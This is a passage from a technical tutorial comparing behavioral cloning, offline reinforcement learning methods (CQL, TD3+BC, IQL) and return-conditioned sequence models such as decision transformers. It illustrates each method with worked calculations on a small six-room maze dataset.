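# Offline reinforcement learning, behavioral cloning and return-conditioned sequence models compared

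## What do cloning and offline reinforcement learning do with the same recorded data?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner takes actions that change its situation, receives numerical rewards, and learns through trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Trial and error is expensive on a robot arm and dangerous in a hospital or on a road, but there are often large logs of what people or older controllers did in these settings. Behavioral cloning, offline RL and return-conditioned sequence models all train a decision rule from such a log, without new trials. Cloning copies the recorded actions. Offline RL estimates how much reward each action leads to and favors those with higher estimates. A return-conditioned model learns which actions went with which total reward, and the user then asks it for actions that go with a high total.

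The choice among these methods is not obvious even to specialists. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, found that earlier comparisons of cloning with offline RL had reached mixed conclusions. Offline RL did far better on tasks that require joining pieces of different recordings, but several other studies found that cloning did better, on both expert and mediocre data. The choice may also matter for safety, because training that searches for high reward can end up exploiting mistakes in the reward's definition, which training that only copies might avoid. Both performance and safety depend on what each method computes from its data, and a maze of six rooms is small enough to show the whole computation.

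### A maze and six recordings

| Landing | Gallery | |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | **Junction** | **Exit** |
| | **Dead end** | |

Doors connect the Start to the Landing above it and to the Junction on its right. From the Landing, a walker can go right to the Gallery, and from the Gallery down to the Junction. From the Junction, the walker can go to the Exit, the Dead end or back up to the Gallery. Every move subtracts one point. The move into the Exit also adds ten, for a net reward of nine. An episode ends at the Exit, at the Dead end or after ten moves.

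The room where the walker stands is the state, and a direction of travel is an action. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes policies that depend only on the current state from more general ones that depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards. A policy for the maze needs only the current room. A trajectory is one recorded episode, and its return is the total reward along it. Many authors multiply each reward by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the return is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ and later rewards count less. Episodes in the maze are short, so we can use $\gamma = 1$. The horizon is the number of steps over which decisions count. It is ten in the maze and roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ in a discounted problem, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

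Six trajectories make up the dataset:

| Recordings | Route | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Start → Junction → Dead end | −1, −1 | −2 |
| 5–6 | Start → Landing → Gallery → Junction → Exit | −1, −1, −1, 9 | 6 |

The first four recordings begin well and end badly, while the last two waste moves at the beginning and finish well. The best route, Start → Junction → Exit, has a return of 8 but isn't among the recordings. The behavior policy is whatever produced these recordings. It may be one person or several people of unequal skill, and the learner usually has no description of it beyond the data.

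### Copying the actions

Behavioral cloning treats the log as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the recorded action as the label. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ the usual loss is

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The cloning loss does not include rewards. When a table can hold the whole policy, the loss is lowest when each action's probability in a state equals its share of the recorded actions there. Four of the six trajectories leave the Start to the right, so the cloned policy goes right with probability 2/3 and up with probability 1/3. At the Junction, four of six go down, so the policy takes the Dead end with probability 2/3 and the Exit with probability 1/3.

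The average return of this policy is 0.67, exactly the average of the six recordings. The copy finds the eight-point route by chance in two episodes out of nine, because it chooses its action at the Junction regardless of how it got there, but nothing in the loss favors that route. Always taking the most frequent action lowers the average return to −2, because the policy then walks right and down every time.

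For continuous actions such as steering angles or motor torques, the common loss is the squared error $(\pi(s)-a)^2$, which *Expert or not?* (2025) traces to Pomerleau's 1991 work on autonomous driving. On mixed data, this loss can fail by averaging different actions. Suppose the walker steers by heading instead of choosing a door. In four recordings it leaves the Junction at 90 degrees below the horizontal, and in two it leaves at 0 degrees. The squared error is smallest at the average, 60 degrees, which points into a wall. Policies that output a full distribution over actions can avoid this averaging, but they still reproduce the bad choices in proportion to their frequency.

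A cloned policy also makes small errors, which grow in sequential problems. This is called compounding error. Suppose the maze had a storeroom off the Landing that no recording enters. A neural network that went into it one time in a thousand would have made a tiny error by the standards of supervised learning. Inside the storeroom, however, it would have no recorded action to imitate, so its output would be close to arbitrary and might lead somewhere even less familiar.

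Suppose the policy slips with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a slip can lose up to one point for that step and for every step that remains. Over $T$ steps, the expected loss can then reach $\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,T(T+1)/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is about 5 points, compared with 0.1 if each slip affected only its own step. This quadratic growth is a worst case in which the policy cannot recover from a slip, and many tasks allow some recovery. The mechanism is still general. In the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, when the data come from an optimal expert, the whole shortfall of cloning comes from states that are missing from the dataset.

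The simplest way to bring rewards into cloning is to discard the poor recordings first. Filtered cloning ranks the trajectories by return, keeps a top fraction, and clones those; papers often write "10%BC" when they keep the best tenth. Keeping the best third of the maze data leaves recordings 5 and 6. The resulting policy goes up, right, down and right for a return of 6 every time, up from 0.67. It cannot reach 8, because the filter keeps or discards whole trajectories, so it discards the useful first move of recordings 1–4 along with their bad ending. A stricter filter raises the quality of the examples but leaves fewer of them, covering fewer states, so the compounding problem can return.

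### Passing value backward

Offline RL asks of each action what reward follows it. Its central object is the Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy these values satisfy a recursion, because the value of a move is its immediate reward plus the value of the best move available in the next state. Q-learning turns the recursion into an update, the Bellman update, and applies it to recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, where $s'$ is the next state:

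$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This is dynamic programming, which computes values step by step from the values of successor states. When a neural network replaces the table, the learner minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

The maze data contain six distinct moves. We start with all values at zero and update each move's value once per sweep, using the values from the previous sweep. For now, we take the maximum only over recorded moves. Moves into the Exit or the Dead end have no successor, so their value is just their reward.

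| Recorded move | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, right (to Exit) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Junction, down (to Dead end) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Start, right (to Junction) | −1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gallery, down (to Junction) | −1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Landing, right (to Gallery) | −1 | −2 | 7 | 7 |
| Start, up (to Landing) | −1 | −2 | −3 | 6 |

In the second sweep, the value of "Start, right" rises to 8, even though every trajectory that began with this move ended with a return of −2. Recordings 1 to 4 contain the step from the Start to the Junction, and recordings 5 and 6 supply the Junction's value of 9. Because both groups pass through the Junction, the update can carry value from recordings 5 and 6 back to the Start along the path of recordings 1 to 4. After four sweeps the values stop changing, and a policy that picks the move with the highest value in each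 room walks Start → Junction → Exit for a return of 8.

Researchers call this stitching. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a dataset that holds one path from A to B and another from B to C, which an agent can combine into a path from A to C. Stitching requires the paths to share a state, so if recordings 5 and 6 had reached the Exit by a separate corridor, no value could have passed between them and the other recordings. Return-conditioned training has no step that transfers value this way, and in general it cannot stitch.

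### Why the plain update fails on fixed data

The table depended on a restriction that ordinary Q-learning lacks. From the Junction, the agent can also move up into the Gallery, though no recording contains this move. Its true value is 7, because going up and coming back down each lose one point before the Exit gives 9. A neural network outputs a value for every action, and it has to extrapolate for actions outside the data. Suppose it outputs 12 for this move.

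No recorded transition starts with that move, so no update ever checks the 12 against an observed result. Because 12 is the highest value at the Junction, updates to the moves that lead there use it, and "Start, right" and "Gallery, down" both rise to 11. A policy that follows the highest values now goes from the Start to the Junction, then back and forth between the Gallery and the Junction until the ten moves run out. Its return is −10, worse than any of the six recordings. More recordings of the same two routes would not change this, because none of them would include the move.

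An overestimate of this kind doesn't require unusually bad luck, because taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average, but the larger of the two is +1 in three cases out of four, so its average is 0.5. With dozens of untested actions in each state, or a continuous range of them, some estimate will nearly always be far too high. The update then copies that error into the estimates for earlier states, where it takes a maximum again.

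Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the term extrapolation error for the underlying problem, poor value estimates for actions outside the dataset. A learner that can still act can try an overvalued action, see the disappointing result and correct the estimate. A learner limited to fixed data still searches for high values but cannot test them. Using an expert demonstrator does not help much either. Fu and colleagues point to earlier results in which standard Q-function methods diverged when run on expert trajectories.

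### Remedies for overestimated actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) acts on the values themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. With $y$ for the Bellman target and $\hat\pi_\beta$ for the action frequencies in the data, the most common version is

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

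The first term is a smooth approximation of the maximum over all actions, so minimizing it mostly lowers the highest values. The second term raises the values of recorded actions in proportion to their frequency. The squared error keeps those values close to their targets, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. In the Junction example, with values of 12 for up, 9 for right and −1 for down, about 95 percent of the downward pressure falls on up, the untested move. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a widely used tutorial, describes the Bellman error as an anchor for recorded actions. The untested move has no such anchor, so its value falls.

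With $\alpha = 1$, solving the formula for the Junction gives the Exit move a value near 7 instead of 9, and the Dead end move a value near 0 instead of −1. The penalty therefore lowers the value of a good but rare action and raises that of a bad but common one. This agrees with the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, which guarantees a lower bound on the policy's expected value when $\alpha$ is large enough, but not on the value of each action. The $\alpha$ that the theorem requires shrinks as the data grow. At $\alpha = 1$ the Exit still ranks well above the Dead end, but once $\alpha$ exceeds about 13 the order reverses, and the learner prefers the most common recorded action, as cloning does.

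TD3+BC leaves the values alone and holds the policy close to the data. TD3 is an existing algorithm for continuous actions, which trains one network for $Q$ and another for a policy that seeks high $Q$. Fujimoto and Gu added the cloning loss to the policy's objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}.$$

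The Bellman targets in TD3 use the policy's own next action, so keeping the policy near the recordings also keeps the targets near values that the data support. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ stops the balance from depending on the units of the reward. Whether rewards are in points or thousands of points, the first term has a typical size of $\alpha$, which was 2.5 in the experiments. The only other change was to rescale the state inputs. Without the cloning term, performance collapsed except on some datasets from random policies. Settings nearer to pure imitation ($\alpha = 1$) or nearer to pure RL ($\alpha = 4$) did worse on some tasks.

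This simplicity is a drawback on mixed data because the squared term pulls the policy toward every recorded action, good or bad. At the Junction, it pulls toward the same 60-degree heading that plain cloning produces, and the $Q$ term has to overcome that pull. Fu and colleagues had expected this kind of problem for any method that stays close to the behavior policy when the data include poor trajectories.

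Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an unrecorded action at all. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduce a second function $V(s)$, the value of a state, and fit it to the $Q$-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\;u^2\,\big], \quad u = Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

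Here $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$ both directions weigh the same, and $V$ becomes the average over recorded actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, actions better than $V$ count nine times as heavily as actions worse than $V$, which drags $V$ up toward the best of them. Statisticians call the result an expectile. The Junction has two recorded actions, worth 9 in a third of cases and −1 in the rest, so the effect is easy to compute:

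| $\tau$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V(\text{Junction})$ | 2.33 | 4.38 | 7.18 | 8.80 |

As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the best value among recorded actions, and Kostrikov and colleagues prove that this holds through all the steps of the recursion. The imaginary 12 never enters. An ordinary squared error then carries the state values backward:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

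Learning $V$ and $Q$ separately helps IQL avoid mistaking luck for a good action. If a mediocre action once happened to land the walker in a good room, a lopsided error applied directly to outcomes would overrate that action. IQL uses $Q$ to average over each action's outcomes, and applies the lopsided error only when comparing actions to fit $V$.

To obtain a policy, the method goes back to cloning and gives each recorded action a weight:

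$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is plain cloning. In the maze, $\tau = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$ raise the probability of the Exit move from one third to over 99.9 percent, and the probability of taking the short way out of the Start from two thirds to about 94 percent. Unlike filtered cloning, this method weights each action separately, so it still learns from the good first move in recordings 1–4 even though they end badly.

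In this maze, averaged values rank the moves correctly without a high $\tau$, but they can fail to do so on harder data. Kostrikov and colleagues built a U-shaped maze in which a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random place, and used data from one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The behavior policy's values fell to nearly zero a short way from the goal, and the policy derived from them was poor. With $\tau = 0.95$, the values stayed close to the true optimum. Raising $\tau$ further makes the optimization harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and the risk of following noise in a finite sample. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for maze navigation and 0.7 for locomotion.

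All of these remedies deal with unfamiliar actions, but not with unfamiliar states. An offline RL policy can choose better actions than the recorded ones and still reach states where it has no data. Kumar and colleagues note in the CQL paper that the Bellman update only visits states from the dataset, but the finished policy may leave them once it runs. Fujimoto and Gu found that every offline algorithm they tested produced policies whose results varied widely from one episode to the next, while those of a policy trained online did not. They suspected the same cause as in cloning, that the policy had never acted in the environment during training.

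### The benchmark datasets

Most comparisons of these methods use a few public dataset collections, most commonly D4RL, by Fu and colleagues. In its locomotion tasks, simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d) should run without falling. "Expert" data come from a fully trained RL policy. "Medium" data are a million steps from a policy whose training stopped early, at roughly a third of expert performance according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). "Medium-replay" data are all the steps recorded during training up to that level, only about 100,000 to 200,000, and "medium-expert" data are half medium and half expert. D4RL also includes AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must often stitch paths together to earn a single reward at the goal, and hand and kitchen tasks with human demonstrations. Scores are computed as $100 \times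 (\text{score}-\text{random})/(\text{expert}-\text{random})$, so 0 matches random actions, 100 matches a task-specific expert, and a policy can exceed 100.

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) released Robomimic, which covers robot-arm tasks such as lifting a cube or fitting a nut onto a peg. Its data comes from people of differing skill and from policies trained with RL. The multi-human sets that *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) uses contain 300 demonstrations per task from six operators. The Atari datasets record online RL agents playing video games with discrete controls during training.

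## How do upside-down reinforcement learning and decision transformers turn a desired return into actions?

A cloned policy mixes the good and bad maze recordings because its only input is the room. Return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) adds a second input, the return that each recording went on to obtain. Recordings 1–4 then serve as correct examples of how to score −2, and recordings 5–6 of how to score 6. After training, the user enters a high return, and the policy outputs the actions that went with that return in the data.

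In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) describe a poor trajectory as optimal supervision for a policy trained to match that trajectory's return. Training can therefore use every trajectory, whereas filtered cloning discards most of them.

### The loss and the policy it produces

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the shared training loss as

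$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi\big(a_t\mid s_t,\, g(\tau)\big),$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$. This is the cloning loss with one more input. When the policy runs, the episode's return is still unknown, so a conditioning function $f$ supplies a number in its place:

$$\pi_f(a\mid s) = \pi\big(a\mid s,\, f(s)\big).$$

Most methods set $f$ at the start of the episode and subtract each reward as it arrives, so $f$ always holds the return-to-go. They also train on the return-to-go, which carries the same information as the full return if the state includes the rewards so far.

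Bayes' rule shows what the ideal policy looks like. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ equals $P(a\mid s,g)$, the share of each action among recordings that passed through $s$ and obtained $g$. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(a\mid s,g) = \frac{P(a,g\mid s)}{P(g\mid s)} = \frac{P(a\mid s)\,P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}.$$

The factor $P(a\mid s)$ is the behavior policy, which we can write as $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$. Putting in the target gives

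$$\pi_f(a\mid s) = \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\;\frac{P(f(s)\mid s,a)}{P(f(s)\mid s)}.$$

The policy is the behavior policy with each action reweighted by how likely that action is to give the target return, compared with the average over all recorded actions. Suppose one decision has two actions, each of which pays either 10 points or nothing:

| Action | Share of recordings | Chance of 10 points | Product | Probability when the target is 10 |
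|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

The products add up to 0.20, the overall chance of earning 10 points. Right is three times as likely to earn 10, so a target of 10 triples its probability from 0.2 to 0.6. The average return rises from 2 points under the behavior policy to 4. Always choosing Right would average 6, but Left keeps a probability of 0.4 because it is so common in the data that its rare 10-point returns add up. More recordings with the same proportions would not change this. With a target of 0, Left's probability is 0.9 and the policy's average return is 1.5.

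The weights also differ from those in implicit Q-learning because they depend on an action's chance of producing one particular return rather than on its average value. A third action that always earned 9 points would therefore get no weight when the target is 10. In the maze, each move always has the same outcome.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed a controller that takes a desired return as input and outputs an action, whereas a Q-function takes an action as input and predicts a return. The controller's input also includes a time limit, so a command has the form "get so much reward within so much time." Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) developed this into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They call the learned mapping from state and command to action probabilities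 the behavior function.

When states and actions are few, counting is enough to compute it. Let $N(s,d^r,d^h)$ be the number of recorded segments that start in state $s$, last $d^h$ steps and collect a total reward of $d^r$, and let $N^a$ be the number of these that begin with action $a$. The behavior function is then

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s,d^r,d^h)}{N(s,d^r,d^h)}.$$

In the maze, the command "6 points in 4 moves" at the Start matches recordings 5 and 6, both of which begin with a move up. The command "−2 points in 2 moves" matches the first two moves of all six recordings, so the behavior function assigns probability 2/3 to going right and 1/3 to going up.

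Any segment of a trajectory can serve as an example, so a short log yields many. The six maze recordings contain 32 segments, and Schmidhuber calculates that a single trial of 1,000 steps gives roughly half a million. Srivastava and colleagues used only segments that run to the end of the episode, of which the maze recordings contain 16. The network therefore had to learn only the kinds of command needed to maximize an episode's total reward.

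Their algorithm was designed for an agent that can still act, and it runs in a loop:

1. The agent takes random actions for a few episodes and stores them in a buffer.
2. Supervised training fits the behavior function to the buffer, using the returns and lengths that the stored segments actually had.
3. The algorithm takes a fixed number of the best stored episodes and computes the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of their returns. It draws a desired return between $M$ and $M+S$, and sets the time limit to their average length.
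4. The agent acts on this command. After every move it subtracts the reward from the desired return and one step from the time limit. The new episodes go into the buffer, which keeps only the best ones, and the loop returns to step 2.

If an agent aims for 200 points and gets 120, the episode is still a correct example, because training labels it with 120. Improvement depends on some episodes scoring higher than earlier ones, either by chance or because the network generalizes well to a slightly higher command. With a fixed log, only the training in step 2 remains, and the user has to choose the command.

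An agent trained on only the best episodes could have learned a single good policy that ignores the desired return. Srivastava and colleagues checked this on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, by giving a trained agent a range of desired returns. The returns it obtained correlated with the desired ones at about 0.98, although some other agents failed to produce very low returns on command. They also tested withholding all rewards until the last step of each episode. The standard RL methods became unstable, slowed down or failed, while upside-down RL kept much of its performance. Upside-down RL needs only the total reward for the rest of the episode, so it doesn't have to pass a late reward back through a chain of value updates.

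Almost any supervised learner can be used. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) allows a random forest, a collection of decision trees, in place of a neural network. The command can take other forms too. Schmidhuber suggests a "more than" command, which is trained by labeling a segment with half or three quarters of the reward it obtained and switching on an extra input. In the two-action example, a "more than 8" command would give weight to the action that always yields 9. Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents on commands that state a relation to the return in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. These worked in a simple choice problem and in CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

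### Conditioning on returns or on advantages

Kumar, Peng and Levine developed reward-conditioned policies at about the same time, with a similar loop of acting, relabeling and retraining. RCP-R conditions on the discounted return-to-go and leaves out the time limit. RCP-A instead conditions on the advantage, which is the return-to-go minus $V(s)$, a learned estimate of the expected return from that state.

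If $V$ is the average recorded return-to-go in each room, it equals 2.33 at the Junction. The Exit move there has an advantage of 9 − 2.33 = 6.67, and the Dead end move has an advantage of −3.33. At the Start, going up has an advantage of 5.33 and going right has an advantage of −2.67. In every room, a high advantage means "better than usual here", so the user doesn't need to know how many points are still available from each room. But the good first move in recordings 1–4 gets a negative label because those recordings end badly.

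Kumar and colleagues also derive the method from a standard optimization problem: maximize the expected return while keeping the distribution of trajectories close to that of the policy that collected the data. With $Z$ for the return and $\eta$ for a constant that sets how close, the solution splits into two parts:

$$p^*(\tau\mid Z) = p(\tau\mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p(Z)\,e^{Z/\eta}.$$

The first equation keeps the distribution of trajectories for each return the same as in the data, and supervised training learns this distribution. The second equation shifts probability toward higher returns, so all of the improvement comes from the user's choice of target returns. In the maze, a return of 6 makes up one third of the data, and $\eta = 4$ would raise its share of the targets to 79 percent.

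RCP-A did substantially better than RCP-R on all the standard tasks in the 2019 experiments. On fixed datasets collected by a half-trained policy, RCP-A beat the average return in the data, while RCP-R performed about as well as plain behavioral cloning.

### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied return conditioning to fixed datasets and replaced the usual policy network with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. At each position, it uses attention to compute a weighted average of information from other positions, and it learns during training how to weight them. The decision transformer turns each step $t$ of a trajectory into three tokens, in this order: the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. It then joins the steps into a single sequence.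 Using the return-to-go instead of past rewards lets the user specify how much reward should still come. The network predicts $a_t$ at the position of $s_t$. A causal mask restricts attention to the current and earlier positions, so the prediction can use the current return-to-go, the current state and the history, but not $a_t$ itself.

The network takes the last $K$ steps as input, which make up $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues used $K = 20$ for the locomotion tasks and 30 or 50 for Atari. Returns, states and actions each pass through their own input layer, and images first pass through a convolutional network. The three tokens of a step share a learned embedding of its position in the episode. Training minimizes the error of the predicted actions, measured by cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. Training the network to predict states and returns as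 well did not improve its performance.

To run the policy, the user supplies a target return and the environment supplies the first state. The model outputs an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before adding the new tokens. With a target of 6, a decision transformer that has learned the maze data perfectly produces this episode:

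| Step | Return-to-go | Room | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Start | up | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | Landing | right | −1 |
| 3 | 8 | Gallery | down | −1 |
| 4 | 9 | Junction | right | 9 |

The return-to-go rises by one on each of the first three moves because each move loses a point, and subtracting a loss adds to the total. At the Junction it is 9, a value that appears there in the data only when the next move is to the Exit. With a target of −2, the model would go right from the Start, reach the Junction with a return-to-go of −1 and move into the Dead end.

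### What the return and the transformer each contribute

The decision transformer adds both a return input and a long history to cloning, so its scores alone cannot tell us which of these helps. Chen and colleagues ran two comparisons on Atari that separate them. One was a cloning baseline with the same network and settings but no return-to-go tokens. The other kept the return but cut the history to a single step, $K = 1$. Scores of 0 and 100 correspond to random play and a professional player:

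| Game | Full model | No return input | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

In every game, removing the history lowered the score more than removing the return did. On Pong, the model without a return input stayed close to professional level, while the one without history played almost like a random policy. Each score is an average of only three training runs, and the Breakout scores varied widely, so the small differences on Qbert may be noise, though the large difference on Pong is hard to explain that way.

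The large effect of history is surprising, because each input already contained several consecutive frames, which showed how objects were moving. Chen and colleagues suggest that past steps help the network identify which policy was acting. The Atari data come from an agent that changed throughout its training, and a few of its recent moves may be enough to tell whether an early or a late version was playing. The single-step model was also a transformer, so the comparison shows the value of history but not whether another kind of network given the same history would do as well.

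On other tasks, neither the transformer nor the history proved necessary. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) used a two-layer feedforward network that received only the current state and the desired outcome. It was competitive with decision transformers and offline RL on a range of tasks that included locomotion, robot manipulation and mazes, but not Atari. In the kitchen and AntMaze tasks, the desired outcome was a goal state instead of a return. This choice made a large difference, but to specify a goal state, the user must know which states bring reward.

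A simple network can also fail by learning to ignore the desired return. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they appended the command to the state, and Kumar and colleagues also found that appending worked worse. Both groups instead used layers in which the command multiplies other signals in the network, to make it hard to ignore. Emmons and colleagues did append the outcome to the state, but they used larger networks than are usual in online RL and tuned the regularization carefully. They argue that the extra capacity is needed because one network has to represent both good and bad policies.

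### Why the trajectory transformer is a different method

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the trajectory transformer at about the same time as the decision transformer appeared. Both are trained on recorded trajectories, but the user of a trajectory transformer never enters a desired return. The model learns to predict every part of the sequence, including the next state and the reward, so it can simulate the environment as well as model the recorded behavior. It divides the range of each number in a state or action into intervals and predicts which interval each number falls in, one number at a time. A robot with 17 state variables and 6 action variables would need 24 tokens per step, counting the reward.

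The program chooses an action by searching through predicted trajectories with beam search, a method from language generation. It extends a set of partial trajectories step by step and keeps those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted return-to-go. The agent takes the first action of the best trajectory, then searches again from the state it reaches. If the program ranks trajectories by probability instead of reward, the same trained model imitates the behavior in its training data.

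In the maze, the result depends on how many moves ahead the search looks. Suppose the model predicts from the current room alone. If the search looks one move ahead from the Start, it chooses up, because the predicted return is −1 plus 7, compared with −1 plus the average of 2.33 that followed from the Junction for going right. If it looks two moves ahead, it can find Start → Junction → Exit, which has a total return of 8, higher than that of any recording. A model that uses the whole history might never generate this route, because every recording that reached the Junction straight from the Start went on to the Dead end.

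Brandfonbrener and colleagues leave the trajectory transformer out of RCSL because of this planning step. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the decision transformer needs no pessimism because it never optimizes a learned function, a process that tends to exploit the function's mistakes. The trajectory transformer does optimize its predictions, since it picks the highest predicted reward. Janner and colleagues guard against such mistakes by drawing the search's candidate actions from the model of recorded behavior, which keeps them close to the data. The return-to-go predictions describe the behavior policy and only guide the search. On the hardest tasks with sparse rewards, Janner's team found it useful to replace these predictions with values from dynamic programming.

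### Choosing the target

The target return varies between papers. Schmidhuber suggests using a known upper limit on the reward, or twice the most the agent has ever obtained. Srivastava and colleagues used a more cautious target when they evaluated their agents: $M$, the average return of the best stored episodes. Chen and colleagues set the target near the best return in the dataset for Breakout and Pong, and at about five times the best for Qbert and Seaquest. They based the locomotion targets on expert performance, but used half of that for HalfCheetah, where it worked better. Expert scores come from outside the dataset, so a user who has only a log of mediocre behavior may not have them.

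A model can also help choose its target return. In a small experiment by Chen and colleagues, a transformer trained on 1,000 random walks through a graph had to find shortest paths. At each node, the transformer predicted which returns were possible, and the program favored the higher ones as targets. The resulting paths were close to optimal, and 15.8 percent of them joined pieces of different training walks.

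Resetting the target along the way makes this joining possible. Suppose recordings 5 and 6 in the maze had begun at the Landing, so that every recording from the Start ended with −2. A target of −2 set once at the Start leads to the Dead end. If the program resets the target in each room to the highest return recorded from there, the target becomes 9 at the Junction and the policy reaches the Exit. With the original six recordings, this method wouldn't find the best route, because the highest return recorded from the Start is 6, and a target of 6 makes the policy go up.

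When the target exceeds every return in the data, the Bayes formula is undefined, because both $P(f(s)\mid s,a)$ and $P(f(s)\mid s)$ are zero. The policy's action then depends on how the network extrapolates. If we ask for 8 at the Start of the maze, a network that treats 8 like the nearest recorded return, 6, goes up and scores 6. If it happened to go right, which nothing in training connects with a target of 8, it would reach the Junction with a remaining target of 9, take the Exit and score 8.

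A target can also move outside the range of recorded returns during an episode. Each wasted move in the maze raises the return-to-go by a point, so a walker who wastes several soon has a target higher than any return recorded from any room. Srivastava and colleagues saw this happen on LunarLander and capped the desired return at an estimate of the maximum.

In experiments, asking for a higher return than any in the dataset has sometimes worked and sometimes failed. On Seaquest, Chen and colleagues beat the dataset's best episode this way. Kumar and colleagues warn that reward-conditioned policies may not generalize to higher returns. An agent that is still collecting data can recover from a target that is too high, because the low-return episode enters the buffer with its true return and corrects the next round of training. With a fixed dataset, the user discovers that the target was too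 high only when the policy runs.

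## What does theory say about when offline reinforcement learning beats cloning?

If an expert had walked the maze thousands of times, visited every room and always taken the best door, cloning would copy the best policy and value estimates would add nothing. Offline RL can do better only when the demonstrator made mistakes or the recordings leave out some situations. In their 2022 comparison of the two methods, Kumar and colleagues derived worst-case guarantees that depend on both factors. Some of their conclusions hold up well, but others rely on conflicting assumptions or on bounds too large to be informative.

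### Measuring how good a dataset is

The theorems bound a policy's expected loss, the gap between its return and the best possible return:

$$\text{Loss}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and the average is over the datasets the recording process could have produced. The dataset consists of $N$ transitions, each drawn independently from a distribution $\mu(s,a)$ over states and actions. Independence is a simplification, because real logs contain trajectories whose steps depend on each other.

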